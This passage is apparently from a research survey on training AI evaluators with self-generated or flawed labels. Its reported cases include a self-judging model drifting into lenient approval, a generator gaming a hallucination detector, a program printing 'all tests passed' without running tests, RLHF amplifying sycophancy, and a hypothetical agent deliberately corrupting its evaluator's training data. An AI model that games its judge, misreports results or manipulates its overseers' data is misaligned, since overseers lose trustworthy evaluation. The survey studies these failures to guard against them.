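The system started with human labels. Mathematicians scored the first set of proofs, which the developers had generated for problems drawn from a pool of 17,503 competition problems. Experts also graded a set of the verifier's analyses, and the developers trained the second checker on those grades. In the rounds before full automation, people labelled new proofs, using the verifier's analyses to find possible flaws.

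A calculation with made-up rates shows why the procedure needs both the repeated passes and the second check. Suppose a single pass catches a certain flaw 20% of the time. If 16 passes are independent, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%. But if each pass also has a 5% chance of reporting a flaw in a sound proof, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, so the procedure would label about 56% of sound proofs as flawed. If the second check removes 90% of false alarms, the false-alarm rate per pass drops to 0.5%, and the procedure would mislabel about 8% of sound proofs.

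The next table assumes that the second check also confirms only 90% of real flaws. The last column gives the share of mislabelled negatives when 5% of the proofs are flawed.

| Rule for a "flawed" label | Flawed proofs caught | Sound proofs condemned | Mislabelled negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 20% | 5% | 83% |
| Any report in 16 passes | 97% | 56% | 92% |
| One confirmed report in 16 passes | 96% | 8% | 60% |
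| Two confirmed reports in 16 passes | 81% | 0.3% | 6% |

When the generator is strong, repeated passes alone make the negative labels less accurate. Even with the second check, most of the negative labels are wrong if one confirmed report is enough to mark a proof as flawed. Requiring two confirmed reports makes the labels usable but discards about 15% of the flawed proofs and 7% of the sound ones. Much of the improvement therefore comes from being able to discard doubtful cases. Neither Adv-RM nor a league that counts everything the agent writes as bad has a similar option for cases where the judge's verdicts conflict.

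Experts judged that the finished system had fully solved 20 of 24 problems from three competitions, including 11 of 12 on the 2024 Putnam, where it scored 118 out of 120 and the best human score was 90. Its proofs for the fully solved problems had passed all 64 of the verifier's checks. For the others, the model could usually identify the real flaws in its own proofs. Because the experts' verdicts came from outside the training loop, this agreement is good evidence that the verifier's judgements were sound, although 24 problems are too few to measure a low error rate.

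### Flaws that no pass can catch

The figure of 0.97 depends on the passes being independent, which is unlikely when the same model makes them all. Suppose the verifier again catches 20% of flaws on average, but always notices the same fifth of them and never notices the rest. Sixteen passes then catch no more flaws than one. The average catch rate is 20% whether or not the passes are independent, so developers can't tell from it alone whether more passes will help.

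Repeated passes thus reveal only errors that vary between passes, just as disagreement between reward models reveals only errors that vary between models. If the verifier has learned a theorem incorrectly, every pass will accept a proof that misuses it, and the procedure will label the proof 1. Training then pushes the generator to write more such proofs, because the verifier's score is its reward. Conversely, if the verifier always marks a valid but unusual technique as an error, and the second check makes the same mistake, every proof that uses the technique enters training as a mislabelled negative.

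A shared misunderstanding is quite likely in this system because the same model does the verifying and the second checks, and the generator starts each round as a copy of the verifier. Shao and colleagues also found that when they prompted the generator to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to mark the proof correct even where the separate verifier easily found flaws. They had to reward honest self-assessment to correct this.

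The damage is limited in mathematics, because a claimed flaw is either there or not, and a model that reasons well enough can usually find out which. It's less clear what a second check would do for a question about values. Suppose the model objects on its first pass that a letter to a grieving family is too formal. On a second pass, it can confirm that the letter is formal, but whether it is too formal depends on what the family would want. The model can judge that only from its existing idea of what they would want, which the training was supposed to improve.

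### Labels that come from how an output was made

Another approach is to ignore the evaluator's opinion and take the label from the way the output came about. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, trained three models together: a challenger that writes difficult tasks, a solver that answers them, and a judge that scores the answers. They didn't want the judge to learn from its own scores, because that could reinforce its biases. Instead, the judge trains on two kinds of pair whose order is fixed in advance:

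- The solver's answer beats the challenger's answer to the same task, because only the solver trains to answer well.
- An answer assembled from solutions to several smaller subtasks beats the solver's answer to the whole task in one go.

Chu and colleagues checked these labels by using a separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, to judge which answer was better. In the first round, its judgments matched 87.9% of the labels on solver–challenger pairs but only 21.1% of those on subtask pairs, because the solver wasn't yet good enough at the subtasks. Training used equal numbers of each, so only about 55% of the labels matched overall, close to the 50% expected from random labels. The match rate later fell to about 66% for solver–challenger pairs and rose to between 70% and 80% for subtask pairs.

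The judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, a separate test of reward models, still rose from 92.6% to 94.0% over ten rounds. Most of the gain came on hard pairs, where the better answer has the plainer style, and accuracy on those rose from 85.1% to 89.9%. This is reassuring because training on assembled answers might have led the judge to favour elaborate ones. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the solver's average score on open-ended tasks also rose, from 9.6 to 20.8, compared with 16.4 when the judge stayed frozen. The advantage over rival methods was much smaller with a model from the Llama family.

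Labels that are right 70% of the time can still help if the mistakes are random, because the right labels outweigh the wrong ones. J-Zero's labels stay near the truth because practice generally improves answers and smaller problems are generally easier. Neither fact provides information about what people value. That information came from the judge's starting point, Skywork-Reward-V2, a leading reward model already trained on a great deal of preference data, although J-Zero's full title describes the method as working "from Zero Data".

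Labelling by origin fails more severely when the agent can gain reward from a wrong label. In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to recognise answers that a source document doesn't support. A generator is trained to write unsupported answers that the detector usually misses, and every answer it writes is labelled "hallucinated" for training. The generator gets no reward if the detector misses the answer in all ten attempts. Otherwise, its reward is the share of attempts in which the detector misses the answer.

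The generator easily earned high rewards by writing answers that the document supported, because the detector correctly found little wrong with them. The detector then trained on these correct answers labelled as hallucinations. Critics of adversarial negative examples worry about this failure, and here it arose from ordinary reward-seeking, without any intention to corrupt the detector.

Yang and colleagues prevented it by using known answers. The generator gets a reward only if its response leaves out the correct answer to the question, or if it names a person, place or other entity that appears in neither the question nor the document. A further penalty discourages refusals and empty replies, which the generator tried next. Yang and colleagues checked ten responses by hand from each version, and found nine real hallucinations with all the safeguards and none when the rule about known answers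 and new names was removed. That difference is too large to be chance, even with such small samples. The true rate of real hallucinations with all the safeguards is much less certain, and could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

With these safeguards, the contest raised a small detector's average score on 11 detection tasks from 82.5 to 83.8 after one round and 84.4 after two. When the generator stayed frozen, the score rose to 83.3 and then fell to 73.6. Training against a generator that adapted therefore helped in a way that more training on the same kind of example didn't. But the generator's examples were trustworthy because their answers were known, and the detector had already learned from human labels before the contest began.

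### Judges that drift

An evaluator trained on its own labels can reach zero loss without being accurate. If it labels every output good, or every output bad, its predictions match its labels perfectly. Researchers have seen systems drift toward both extremes.

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier et al., 2026) trained a single model both to follow instructions and to judge its own responses against a checklist for each prompt. The model could therefore raise its reward either by answering better or by judging more leniently. Without safeguards, it drifted towards approving everything. Its measured reward rose, while its score on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps.

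The training used three safeguards. First, the model also trained as a judge on examples with known labels. Second, it trained on its own recent outputs only when repeated verdicts mostly agreed, with at least 75% "yes" for a positive label and at most 37.5% for a negative one. Third, a penalty discouraged "yes" verdicts on responses that had failed overall. With all three safeguards and eight verdicts per checklist item, the IFEval score rose to 77.0% after 100 steps.

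That is only about three points above the starting score. In separate runs, the same model reached 84.2% and 85.0% with larger models as outside judges, and 88.9% with the program that checks the instructions. Those runs lasted five times as long, so the comparison isn't exact. But when Dash and colleagues used a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge, 200 steps of training produced no improvement. The known labels and the penalty seem to have prevented a collapse without giving the model much new to learn.

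Dash and colleagues also give some evidence on whether smaller questions make judging easier. One of their outside judges recognised only 48% of fully correct responses when judging each response as a whole, but 87% of satisfied requirements when judging them one at a time. (Part of the gap arises because the judge considered the content of the response as well as the rules.) Judging requirements separately is useful for a reward that averages over the checklist. It helps much less if a response is labelled bad for failing any item, because false alarms build up across questions as they do across passes. With five requirements and independent errors, the judge would accept a fully correct response only about half the time (0.87⁵).

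*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies a system in which a model writes many solutions to each mathematics problem, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Voting works because a problem usually has only one correct answer, while mistakes are spread over many wrong ones. But the model is rewarded for matching the majority, so its answers become more alike. If the majority is wrong, training reinforces the mistake, and later votes mark it as correct. Pan and colleagues call this the "consensus trap". Under an earlier method based on voting alone, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80%, while the share of correct labels stayed near 70%.

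Their remedy is to have the model check the reasoning as well as count how often each answer appears. It writes 32 solutions, takes the most common answer, and checks up to eight of the solutions that reached it. The problem stays in training only if most of those solutions pass. The model learns to check by treating solutions with the most common answer as correct and one with the rarest answer as incorrect. The rarest answer is almost always wrong, so these negative examples are fairly reliable even though nobody has labelled them.

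As training went on, the checks rejected more of the wrong majority answers, rising from 22% to nearly 50%, and only about 5% of the right ones. If three quarters of the majority answers are right before filtering, about 85% of those kept at the later rates would be right, which is close to the 88% that Pan and colleagues measured. Average test accuracy was 4.7 to 5.9 points higher than with voting alone.

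However, the model still accepted about half of the wrong majority answers, which are mistakes it also repeats. Having equal numbers of positives and negatives also mattered. A comparison system that didn't keep them equal, and that used a different training algorithm, rejected almost every solution, right or wrong.

Voting among a model's answers gives reliable labels only when correct answers agree and wrong ones differ. The first condition fails for tasks like writing condolence letters, where good answers vary. The second fails when the model has learned a bias from its training data, which causes similar errors in many answers. If most of its answers flatter the user, a vote would favour flattery, and checks by the same model might well approve it.

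### What self-labelling costs

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance a model loses when it trains only on its own labels. They used logic puzzles in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and each puzzle has one solution that a program can check. A model wrote solutions, judged each one several times, and trained to prefer those it had judged correct. In a more elaborate version, it revised the solutions it had rejected and trained on the cases where the revision passed. For comparison, they trained the same models with labels from the known solutions.

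| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Best result after one round with own labels | One round with known solutions | Own-label gain as a share of the known-solution gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% | 13% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 42.2% | 46.6% | 72% |
| 12 billion | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% | 87% |

The trend favours self-labelling, because larger models lost less by it, and for the largest the remaining gap is within the margin of error. Current models are far more capable, so they might do at least as well on puzzles like these. But the study trained the model that writes the solutions, not a separate evaluator, and no opponent was searching for the judge's mistakes, whereas an adversarial agent would concentrate on whatever errors remained.

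More rounds of self-labelling didn't close the gap for the 4-billion-parameter model. Three rounds brought the model to 44.1%, and two rounds that moved from easier to harder puzzles brought it to 44.8%. But one round with its own labels followed by one with known solutions brought it to 53.2%, so known solutions still helped after the model had learned most of what it could from its own labels. Qi and colleagues also found that self-labelling raised the chance of solving a puzzle on the first try but barely changed the chance of solving it at least once in 32 tries. The model seems to have become more consistent at finding solutions it could already reach.

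Training the same model on a broader set of prompts, many of which have no answer that a program can check, produced smaller gains of 1.6 points on one mathematics benchmark and 2.9 on another. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't reliably tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones, although they can't rule out that the prompts were less relevant to the benchmarks. Questions about values are even less like logic puzzles, so the results for the 12-billion-parameter model provide little evidence about them.

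### An agent that misleads on purpose

In all these systems, the agent harms the labels only as a side effect of seeking reward. A capable agent might also harm them deliberately, since its outputs are the evaluator's training data. Bricman raised a version of this concern about future exploitation, where the simulated stronger agent might try to corrupt the evaluator's update.

Suppose an agent would do better in the long run if the evaluator stopped rewarding admissions of error. The agent could include such admissions in outputs that it expects the judge to reject for other reasons. The evaluator might then learn to treat admissions of error as a sign of bad work. More passes and second checks wouldn't help, because every label would be correct.

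The rejected outputs this strategy relies on earn a low reward, so ordinary training makes the agent less likely to produce them. To keep using the strategy, the agent would have to prioritize the future evaluator over its present score, even as training pushed against that preference. None of the systems described here showed any sign of this. The hallucination generator did fill its opponent's training data with wrong labels, but only because doing so earned it an immediate reward.

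Labels from outside the contest would give some protection against an agent that tried to mislead, because it couldn't influence the labels directly. But it could still influence which examples people see. If the agent deliberately built a false pattern into the outputs it submitted, a person might judge every output correctly and still teach the evaluator that pattern. Developers could reduce this risk by adding examples that the agent had no part in choosing, including good outputs with the features that its rejected ones share.

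## Whether accurate values can be learned from inaccurate preferences

People are the main source of labels for questions about values, but they misread answers, overlook factual errors and favor answers that agree with them. An evaluator trained on their labels might still learn what they really value, depending largely on whether their mistakes are random or systematic.

### Random and systematic errors

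Suppose that people with time to reflect would prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time, but 20% of the labels flip at random. A then wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the comparisons. The preference looks weaker, but A is still ahead. In general, if a share ε of the labels flips, a true preference of p appears as

ε + (1 − 2ε)p,

which rises with p as long as ε is below one half. Random errors therefore leave the answers in the right order, and the main cost is that developers need more data. For A's expected lead over an even split to reach two standard errors, they need about 21 comparisons with accurate labels and about 65 with the noisy ones.

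Now suppose that no labels flip, but raters add 1 point to any answer that flatters the user. A flattering answer that is really 0.5 points worse than an honest one will look 0.5 points better. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it would win σ(−0.5) = 38% of comparisons if raters were accurate, but it wins σ(0.5) = 62%. The standard error on that share is about 5 percentage points after 100 comparisons and 0.5 after 10,000, so more data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the ranking.

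Both examples produce a share of 62%, but the winning answer is better in the first and worse in the second. A developer therefore cannot tell from the share alone whether the winning answer is better.

Real preference data contain systematic errors. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* found that people's preference scores give too little weight to factual accuracy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people tended to prefer responses that matched the user's views. The preferences recorded also depend on how developers ask for them. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) compared the preferences implied by ratings, where annotators score each answer separately, with those implied by rankings, and found that the two disagreed 60% of the time for both human and AI annotators.

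Asking several people about each pair of answers reduces random errors but makes systematic ones worse. If each of five raters independently makes a random error 20% of the time, the majority is wrong 6% of the time. But if each has a 62% chance of preferring the worse, flattering answer, the majority prefers it 72% of the time, or about 90% of the time with 25 raters. *Rater State Bias* warns that raters who work under the same conditions may develop the same bias, which checks for agreement won't remove. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* gives more weight to labels on which annotators agree, and reports better results than standard methods. This is sensible when errors are mostly random, but it would also give more weight to any error that most annotators share.

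### What an adversarial agent adds

Ordinary training already exaggerates a systematic error. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed language models' tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. Under the usual training objective, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the learned reward and β is the weight on the KL penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Agreement becomes more common if answers that agree get a larger average multiplier than answers that don't.

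The table applies this formula to an agent that starts by flattering users 20% of the time. In the middle column, flattering answers score 0.5 points higher than honest ones because the raters overrate flattery by 1 point. In the last column, the raters don't make that mistake.

| KL weight β | Flattering answers, biased raters | Flattering answers, unbiased raters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% |
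| 1 | 29% | 13% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 0.2% |

A bias that lets flattery win 62% of comparisons can therefore produce an agent that flatters almost all the time. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that this changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they considered. They also point out that, under strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can make agreement more common even if corrections score higher on average.

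An agent that trains against this evaluator will soon find flattering answers, and what the evaluator learns from them depends on who labels them. If the same raters label them, the evaluator learns nothing new. Each time the flattering answer wins, training widens the score gap with a weight of 0.38, and each time it loses, training narrows the gap with a weight of 0.62. The flattering answer wins 62% of the time, so the two effects (0.62 × 0.38 and 0.38 × 0.62) cancel exactly, and even thousands of adversarial examples would not correct the mistake.

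If the developers automatically mark everything the agent writes as bad, the result depends on the positive examples people chose. If none of these are flattering, flattering answers score 0 and training removes the agent's flattery. But suppose 30% of them are flattering because the people who chose them like flattery. While the agent flatters 60% of the time, the best discriminator gives a flattering answer 0.3/(0.3 + 0.6) = 0.33 and an honest one 0.7/(0.7 + 0.4) = 0.64, which pushes the agent towards honesty. Once the agent's rate drops to 30%, both score 0.5, so training no longer favours honest answers and the agent keeps flattering as often as the positive examples do.

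Adv-RM wouldn't catch this error either if its comparison model had learned from the same raters.

However, the agent makes the error easier to see. Developers might not notice a small bias toward flattery in a table of comparisons, but they would probably notice an agent that flatters 97% of the time, and could then correct the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues show that the smallest correction that keeps agreement from rising above its starting level is a penalty on answers that agree with the user. In the example, a penalty of 0.5 points would return the agent to flattering 20% of the time, and a penalty of 1 point would remove the raters' bias completely. But to set the penalty, somebody has to decide that the raters were wrong about flattery and by how much, and the comparisons don't contain that information.

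*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that developers should rely more on negative constraints than on positive preferences. It claims that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy, because a comparison reduces everything a person cares about to a single choice, and agreement with the user is a simple feature that still shows up in those choices. The paper is right that more preference data won't solve the problem. It's less clear that negative labels would, since a rater who enjoys flattery may also fail to mark a flattering answer as wrong. Negative labels would help if people spot flattery more reliably when they are looking for it, which seems plausible but needs testing.

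### Modelling the people who give the labels

If developers know how raters go wrong, they can allow for it. One simple approach gives each rater a level of trust. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) uses a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which rater k prefers A to B with probability

σ(αₖΔ),

where Δ is A's true lead and αₖ is the rater's trust. With a lead of 1, a rater with α = 1 picks A 73% of the time, one with α = 0 picks at random, and one with α = −1 picks A only 27% of the time. Training estimates the rewards and the trust levels together. It can then ignore the random rater and reverse the labels of the contrary one, so even consistently wrong labels become useful. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* also estimates rewards and reliability together, for paid workers who may lack knowledge or click at random to earn more.

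This approach has two limits. If every trust level and every reward changes sign, αₖΔ stays the same, so the model fits the data equally well whether most raters are reliable or most are contrary and the rewards are reversed. Developers have to assume that most raters are reliable, which is usually safe. The more serious limit is that one number per rater can't represent a mistake that everyone makes about one kind of answer. If all the raters overrate flattery, the model will assign them all high trust levels and give flattery a high reward.

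*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* instead adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how closely an annotator's feedback should match their true values, given what they know and how well they can judge. In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than those trained with existing methods. The adjustment can correct an error that annotators share if developers can predict where the annotators will be unreliable.

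Raters with good values can still give misleading labels if they have false beliefs about the AI. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a perfect driver but much worse for one that might steer over the edge. A rater who overestimates the car's driving ability will prefer the short road, and training on that preference could cause a crash that the rater wanted to avoid.

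Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on how much a rater's error can hurt the trained agent in a simple case. If the rater's estimate of one action's value differs by δ from the ideal value, the agent loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in expected return, where γ is the discount on later rewards. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the loss is at most 1. The proof assumes noiseless preferences between single steps and an agent that respects all of them. They also found in a study with people that simple priming about the agent's abilities significantly changed the preferences people gave. Developers could therefore reduce this sort of error by telling raters what the agent can do.

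Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling what the evaluator believes the AI did. For example, someone might approve of a program because its log reads "all tests passed", even though the program printed that line without running any tests. Developers who know about this false belief can infer that the person wanted the tests to run. Otherwise, the reward model may learn that people like the line in the log.

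In some settings, a model of human error is enough to recover a person's priorities exactly. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) considers a doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who isn't having one and 1 − c the loss from missing someone who is. The best rule is to treat whenever the chance of a heart attack is at least c. If the doctor treats everyone above 10% and nobody below, then c is 0.1, and the doctor considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

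This works only if some cases are uncertain. If the tests always gave a definite answer, every sensible doctor would make the same decisions, and any value of c would fit them. With enough uncertain cases near the threshold, the number of decisions researchers must observe grows in proportion to the precision they want, so halving the error takes about twice as many decisions.

Laidlaw and Russell then allow the doctor to be imperfect, for instance by ignoring part of the patient's record. If researchers know what the doctor ignores, they can still find c. They can sometimes find it even if they don't know, provided the ways the doctor might be going wrong meet a further condition. The result is encouraging, but it applies to choices between two options where a correct answer exists, and it assumes the doctor makes the best decision that the limited information allows.

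Developers can also combine different kinds of evidence. People often approve of things they don't do, such as going to bed early. A conflict between what someone does and what they endorse suggests an error in one of the two, as does a conflict between ratings and rankings. Developers can use these conflicts to find possible errors, but they still have to decide which evidence to believe.

### Strong models trained on weak labels

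Another reason for optimism is that the evaluator starts as a language model pretrained on a large amount of text about honesty, kindness and medicine. Labels may only need to indicate which of the concepts it learned in pretraining matter for the task. In that case, it might learn the standard people intended rather than their mistakes in applying it.

Researchers study this question by training a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor, and the strong model often does better than the supervisor. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) used small language models to write flawed answers to mathematics problems, database queries and everyday instructions, then trained larger models on those answers. In one case, a 7-billion-parameter model supervised a 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model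 beat its supervisor on every task, but it fell well short of the same model trained on correct answers because it had learned to imitate some of the mistakes.

The usual next step is to improve the model with comparisons. Ye and colleagues used DPO, which trains a model on preferences without a separate reward model, and found little or no improvement when the comparisons were unreliable too. The model exploited errors in the comparisons when the KL penalty was weak, and couldn't change enough to unlearn its earlier mistakes when the penalty was strong.

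Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to repair the training data:

1. Split the data into two halves and train a separate model on each.
2. Have each model write new answers for the half it didn't train on, since a model tends to repeat the mistakes in its own training data.
3. Ask the unreliable supervisor to compare each new answer with the existing one.
4. Replace the existing answer if the supervisor prefers the new one, up to 15% of the data per round, starting with the choices the supervisor is most confident about.
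5. Train a new model from scratch on the revised data, and repeat.

Over several rounds, this beat DPO by less than 10 percentage points in all four settings with simulated supervisors. The comparisons were essential, since performance got worse when the researchers replaced 15% of the answers each round without asking the supervisor.

Ye and colleagues write that the data improve as long as the supervisor picks the better answer more than half the time. This is true when the new answer is better about as often as the old one. If 100 new answers are better and 100 are worse, a supervisor who is right 60% of the time makes 60 good replacements and 40 bad ones. But if the old answer is better three times as often, the supervisor has to be right more than 75% of the time for the data to improve. If the supervisor reliably prefers flattery, each round will add more flattery to the data.

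The researchers also tested the method with people. Workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers, and 30 seconds to a minute for each comparison. Over two rounds of 1,000 comparisons per method, refinement kept improving the model, while DPO improved slowly or levelled off. In both rounds, workers chose the model's answer over a human one with at least moderate confidence more than 20% of the time. One worker replaced another's description of a "random forest" as an unmapped area of woodland with the model's explanation of the machine-learning method.

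This is good evidence that a model can learn more than its labels contain, but the woodland answer was an easy mistake to correct. The pretrained model already knew what a random forest was, and anyone who compared the two answers could see which was right. The results also most resembled the simulations with reliable comparisons, so raters could probably judge these answers easily even under time pressure. A rater's preference for flattery is different because it affects the comparisons as well.

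*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives a mathematical account of which errors a student model inherits from its supervisors. The student learns the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both of two cases, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether it can represent the larger part of their error. The theory covers only linear learners with squared error. If something similar holds for language models, they would probably learn their supervisors' bias toward flattery, because "agrees with the user" is a simple pattern that they can easily represent.

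Li and Cai also prove that disagreement between supervisors, like disagreement between reward models, doesn't reveal a shared error. They describe two possible worlds, and each of the two supervisors gives the same answers in both. The student should give the supervisors weights of 5/8 and 3/8 in one world, and 3/8 and 5/8 in the other. Unlimited unlabelled data can't show which world the student is in, but a few clean labels can. A few very careful human judgements might therefore be more useful to an evaluator of human values than many quick ones.

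*Trust Functions* (2026) surveys earlier results on weak labels and reaches a similar view. Strong models can surpass their supervisors, but they have still performed worse than models trained on correct labels, and confidently wrong labels can do severe damage when the data change. The paper therefore proposes learning which weak labels to trust.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), from Anthropic and others, fine-tunes a model without human labels, using labels that the model generates itself and that are chosen for how well they fit together. This did as well as training on the correct labels, and better than training on labels from crowdworkers, at checking mathematics, judging truthfulness and comparing answers for helpfulness. The paper also uses this method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet.

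*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) applied the same method to moral judgements. It generated labels for 4,000 examples, trained a reward model on them, and used that model to label the rest. The final reward model answered 71.3% to 75.4% of the test questions correctly, close to the accuracy of one trained on human labels.

These results suggest that pretrained models already contain much of what people think about right and wrong. They can't show that a model has learned better values than its labellers, because the test answers on moral questions also come from people, so a model that had corrected a common human mistake would be marked wrong. Models also learn about morality from human writing, which contains plenty of flattery and prejudice, and labels chosen for being consistent with each other could all share the same bias.

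### Why behaviour doesn't separate values from mistakes

All of these methods rely on some idea of where people go wrong. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that observing people isn't enough to work this out.

They describe a person as a planner p and a reward R. The reward is what the person wants, and the planner, which includes all of the person's biases and mistakes, turns those wants into actions. An observer sees only the behaviour p(R), which many different combinations of planner and reward can produce. The table shows five explanations of someone who always picks a flattering answer over an honest one.

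| Planner | Reward for honesty | Reward for flattery | What an AI that maximised the reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the higher reward | 0 | 1 | Flatter |
| Picks the lower reward | 0 | −1 | Be honest |
| Picks flattery whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Anything |
| Adds 1 point for flattery, then picks the higher total | 0.5 | 0 | Be honest |
| Subtracts 1 point for flattery, then picks the lower total | −0.5 | 0 | Flatter |

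The second row is the negation of the first, and the fifth is the negation of the fourth. In general, let −p be the planner that treats any reward the way p would treat its opposite. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R),

so for every explanation of a person's behaviour, there is another that fits equally well and says they want the exact opposite.

More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. This problem is worse than having many evaluators that fit the same correct labels, because new situations can sometimes settle which of those evaluators is right. Asking people what they want doesn't help either, since their answer is more behaviour that each planner-reward pair can explain. Without assumptions about the planner, whatever an AI does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward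 that fits the evidence.

Choosing the simplest explanation can't reliably distinguish a person's values from their opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The first three rows need little more than a description of the behaviour and a short rule such as "pick the higher reward". Negating both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program's length.

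They also argue that a reasonable explanation of a real person would be much longer than the degenerate ones, which either contain no mistakes or treat every action as one. A reasonable explanation would have to specify every bias and its exact size, which would take thousands of details. In one experiment on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

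The paper presents this last part as a conjecture. The reasonable explanation is certainly complicated, but so is human behaviour, and the shortest description of that behaviour might rely on the person's actual goals and biases. Physicists also face endless artificial theories that fit all their data, and preferring simple theories still works well for them. If the brain does contain something like a planner and a reward, we might find them by preferring simple explanations.

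Even then, the negated pair would be almost as short. A strict preference for simplicity may not settle the choice in a meaningful way, because "pick the lower total" is no longer than "pick the higher total", and which version is shorter may depend on arbitrary features of the programming language. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the result, explains why this matters more than it does in physics. Two physical theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable in practice, but an AI that acts on one account of a person's values may do the opposite of an AI that acts on another, even if both accounts make the same predictions.

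### Which assumptions are reasonable

Armstrong and Mindermann say that their result is "no reason for despair". People constantly work out what others want and where they have gone wrong, and they often agree about it. The result implies that people share some assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set of them, together with enough data, would let an AI infer the rest.

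Some of these assumptions are hard to dispute. The second and fifth rows of the table are wrong if people usually do better by their own standards than they would by trying to fail, and the third is wrong if people want anything at all. The theorem is therefore less alarming in practice than it first appears, because nobody would build an AI that assumes people pursue what they hate.

The first and fourth rows are harder to tell apart. In the first, the person enjoys flattery and gets it. In the fourth, the person would be better off with honesty but falls for flattery. Both descriptions fit real people, and which is right probably depends on the situation. Most patients would want an accurate test result even if a reassuring one felt better at the time, but someone who shows a friend a poem may really want the compliment.

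Developers could look at what people say later, when they know the answer was flattery. If people regret their choice, that supports the fourth row, assuming their later judgement is better than their earlier one. That assumption is usually sensible but sometimes wrong, because hindsight has its own biases. An adversarial agent can't settle the question however many flattering answers it finds, because both rows predict that the person will choose them.

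People also lack shared assumptions about unfamiliar cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study that found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Another found that people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of the questions can also change what people say about their values. An evaluator that has to judge the plans of a very capable agent would meet many cases that are too new for people in any culture to have agreed on.

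### Whether biased values would be good enough

Some people think an evaluator doesn't have to correct every human mistake. One commenter in an online discussion of reward learning argued that an AI with the biased values shown in people's stated preferences would probably still keep those people safe and give them time to work out what they really value.

This argument is reasonable if the biases stay about as large as they are in people. Most people flatter and enjoy flattery, and society still functions. But training might amplify the biases. In the earlier table, a modest bias in the labels produced an agent that flattered 97% of the time. The argument is much stronger for an AI that optimises gently and lets people correct it. It also assumes that the biases don't make people less willing to correct the AI, which a fondness for agreement may do.

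Others doubt that people can be wrong about their values. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, who wrote about combining human and AI judgement in oversight, describe people as "definitionally accurate" about human values, meaning that something is a human value only if people actually hold it. In their view, if nobody would endorse an AI's action even under the best conditions for judging it, the action isn't in line with human values. They accept that people can misjudge their own values when they are rushed, lack expertise or face bad incentives, and they later conceded that the word "accuracy" could mislead. They propose improving the conditions in which people judge. For example, carefully selected people might deliberate over a series of questions while an AI turns their answers into proposed principles, points out inconsistencies and revises the draft after criticism.

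A commenter, Charlie, objected that there may be no neutral conditions to find. People's conclusions change with what they happen to have read and how someone frames the argument, and some would say their snap judgements are an important part of who they are. Charlie would rather have an AI learn a notion of values that allows for people's inconsistency and disagreement. An AI that predicted well enough could then work out what a committee would decide without the committee having to meet. Bridgers and colleagues replied that people would still have to check whether the AI had learned the right notion and predicted the committee correctly.

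Bridgers and colleagues seem to be right on this last point, at least until there is another way to test such predictions. But Charlie's objection also applies to their proposal. Whoever chooses the "best conditions" for judgement decides which human answers count as mistakes, and that is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

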